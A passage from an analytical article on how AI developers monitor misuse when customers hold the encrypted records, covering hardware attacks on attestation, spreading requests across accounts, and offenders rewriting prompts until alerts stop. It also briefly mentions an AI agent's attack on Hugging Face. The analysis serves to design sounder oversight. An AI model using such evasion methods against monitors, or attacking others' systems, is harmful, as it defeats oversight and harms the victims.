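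Attackers with physical access to the hardware are a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device built for under $1,000 to record encrypted data as it travels between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypted the same data at the same location identically each time, which created patterns that the researchers used to extract secret keys, including keys that sign attestation statements. Someone with such a key can forge the statement in step 4, so that an unprotected machine passes the customer's check. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Another group had recently attacked older memory with a device costing about $50.

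These attacks require physical access to the server and control of its main software. That rules out most hackers, but not the company that owns the data centre. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, say that their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. If the bank wants protection from OpenAI, it would be safer with servers in another company's data centre, because OpenAI and that company would then have to cooperate to read the bank's prompts.

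Software around the isolated environment can also leak information. The security company NCC Group reviewed Google's system and found that the timing of traffic through a relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once.

### Who controls the software

By this standard, EFS offers the bank better protection on Bedrock than on Anthropic's own platform. On Bedrock, Anthropic writes the monitoring software and AWS runs it, so Anthropic could collect the bank's text only if AWS let the software send it out. On its own platform, Anthropic also processes every prompt, so the bank has to trust Anthropic to delete its copy, as it would under ordinary zero data retention.

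Anthropic did not mention attestation when it announced EFS. Unless it has added attestation since, "Anthropic cannot read the records" means that its staff have neither the keys nor an approved way to get access. It does not rule out someone at Anthropic obtaining the text by changing the software. The arrangement is still an improvement over storing the records at Anthropic, because a thief or a court would find much less there.

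OpenAI similarly promises that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but its software must still be able to use those keys, at least briefly. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building private infrastructure, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. OpenAI has not said which of these techniques Private Safety Processing uses. Tetali also lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

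### Attacks through several customers

Customer-held records make it harder to connect an attacker's activity across customers. Take the earlier attacker who sends a suspicious request every five days on average, and has a 71% chance of leaving the five that a reviewer needs in a 30-day window. If the attacker spreads the same requests evenly over accounts stolen from a bank, a law firm and a hospital, each customer's window holds only two on average. The chance that at least one of the three windows holds five is:

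1 − (1 − 5.3%)³ ≈ 15%

A central store would still have a 71% chance, provided the developer could tell that the three accounts belonged together.

Both companies say they want to detect misuse spread across accounts, but neither has explained whether that includes accounts at different customers or only accounts at the same customer. Anthropic receives metadata, so it might notice the same network address at the bank and the law firm. OpenAI could compare safety signals, but it receives a signal only if the software has already found something suspicious at one of the customers.

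The developer could run a program that searches several customers' records together inside one isolated environment. Each customer's key service would first check the program, and the program would send out only an alert. This is technically plausible, but a law firm, for example, would have to let the program read its clients' documents alongside a bank's. Many customers would probably refuse, and the program would become a very attractive target for thieves.

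A less intrusive method would be for each customer's monitor to send the developer a numerical description of any suspicious request, so that the developer could group similar requests, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor did. However, someone can sometimes reconstruct much of a text from such a description, so it would reveal far more than a category and a severity.

### When the customer is the offender

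Sending alerts to the customer works well if a thief has stolen the bank's credentials, because the bank wants to stop the thief. But if the customer is a company set up to attack others, the alert would warn the attacker, and the transcript IDs would show which requests had triggered it. The company could then keep rewriting those requests until they no longer triggered alerts.

Anthropic has several defences against this. It offers EFS only to eligible organisations, so an offender would have to pass its checks. It receives its own copy of each alert and can presumably act if the customer does nothing. Live classifiers also still block dangerous requests. These measures are probably enough for a large bank with a reputation to protect, but they are weaker for a small company that resells Claude to strangers. Anthropic will face that problem more often as it extends the system to products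 built on its models.

A customer that holds its own records can also delete them. Anthropic's software would presumably detect that it could no longer open the storage, but it might not detect that a few records were missing. Cloud providers sell storage that prevents even the owner from deleting a file before a set date, and a developer could require customers to use it. Neither company has said whether it requires this.

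A developer that keeps a hash of each encrypted record could at least detect tampering. If someone deleted or altered a record, its hash would no longer have a match, although the developer could not recover the original. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the text. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a customer that sends a million requests a day would take up less than a gigabyte over 30 days.

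The developer also loses control of the investigation. METR could study the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI gave it the transcripts. If the bank's agent broke into another company, the bank would decide whether to release the records, and its lawyers might advise against it. Police or the victim could ask a court for them, but that would take much longer than consulting records the developer could already read.

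### False alarms and appeals

Customers have to review the alerts that the developer's staff would otherwise review. Help Net Security warned security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If the bank had 50,000 employees using Claude and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each month, the security team would have 50 false alarms to check, which would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. A large bank can easily do that, and its staff are better placed than Anthropic's to know that a suspicious question came from the team that tests the bank's defences.

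The developer then has to decide how much to trust the customer's answer. If the bank reports that an alert was false, Anthropic cannot check by reading the transcript. It could compare the report with the metadata it holds, or become more suspicious if the same customer dismisses many serious alerts.

Appeals are harder under OpenAI's system because OpenAI may act on a category and a severity alone. A law firm wrongly banned for planning a cyberattack could clear itself by sharing the conversation, but that might reveal a client's privileged documents. OpenAI could let a reviewer chosen by both sides read the text, or let the firm submit a redacted version, but it has not announced either.

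Detectors are also harder to improve without the text. Anthropic promises not to use customer records to train its classifiers, so when the bank corrects a false alarm, Anthropic learns that the alert was wrong but cannot study the exchange. It will have to improve the detector with traffic from other users, invented examples or cases that customers volunteer, which may look quite different from a bank's work.

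### Updating the detectors

Customer-held records do preserve one important benefit of ordinary storage, since Anthropic could still run an updated detector on the past month's records.

Attestation complicates these updates, because any change to the program changes its hash. If the bank takes two weeks to inspect each new version, the old detector keeps running for those two weeks, which gives attackers time to exploit it. If the bank approves every version automatically, it is trusting the developer again. Publishing every hash in a public log, as Apple does, is a reasonable compromise. The developer could update quickly, but it could not secretly give one customer a version that copied that customer's text.

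The developer might also separate the detector from the part of the program that controls what leaves the isolated environment. Auditors would inspect this second part carefully and let it send out only a category and a severity. The developer could then change the detector often without creating a new way for text to escape. It could also keep the detector's details secret from attackers, although customers then could not check what kinds of activity it detects.
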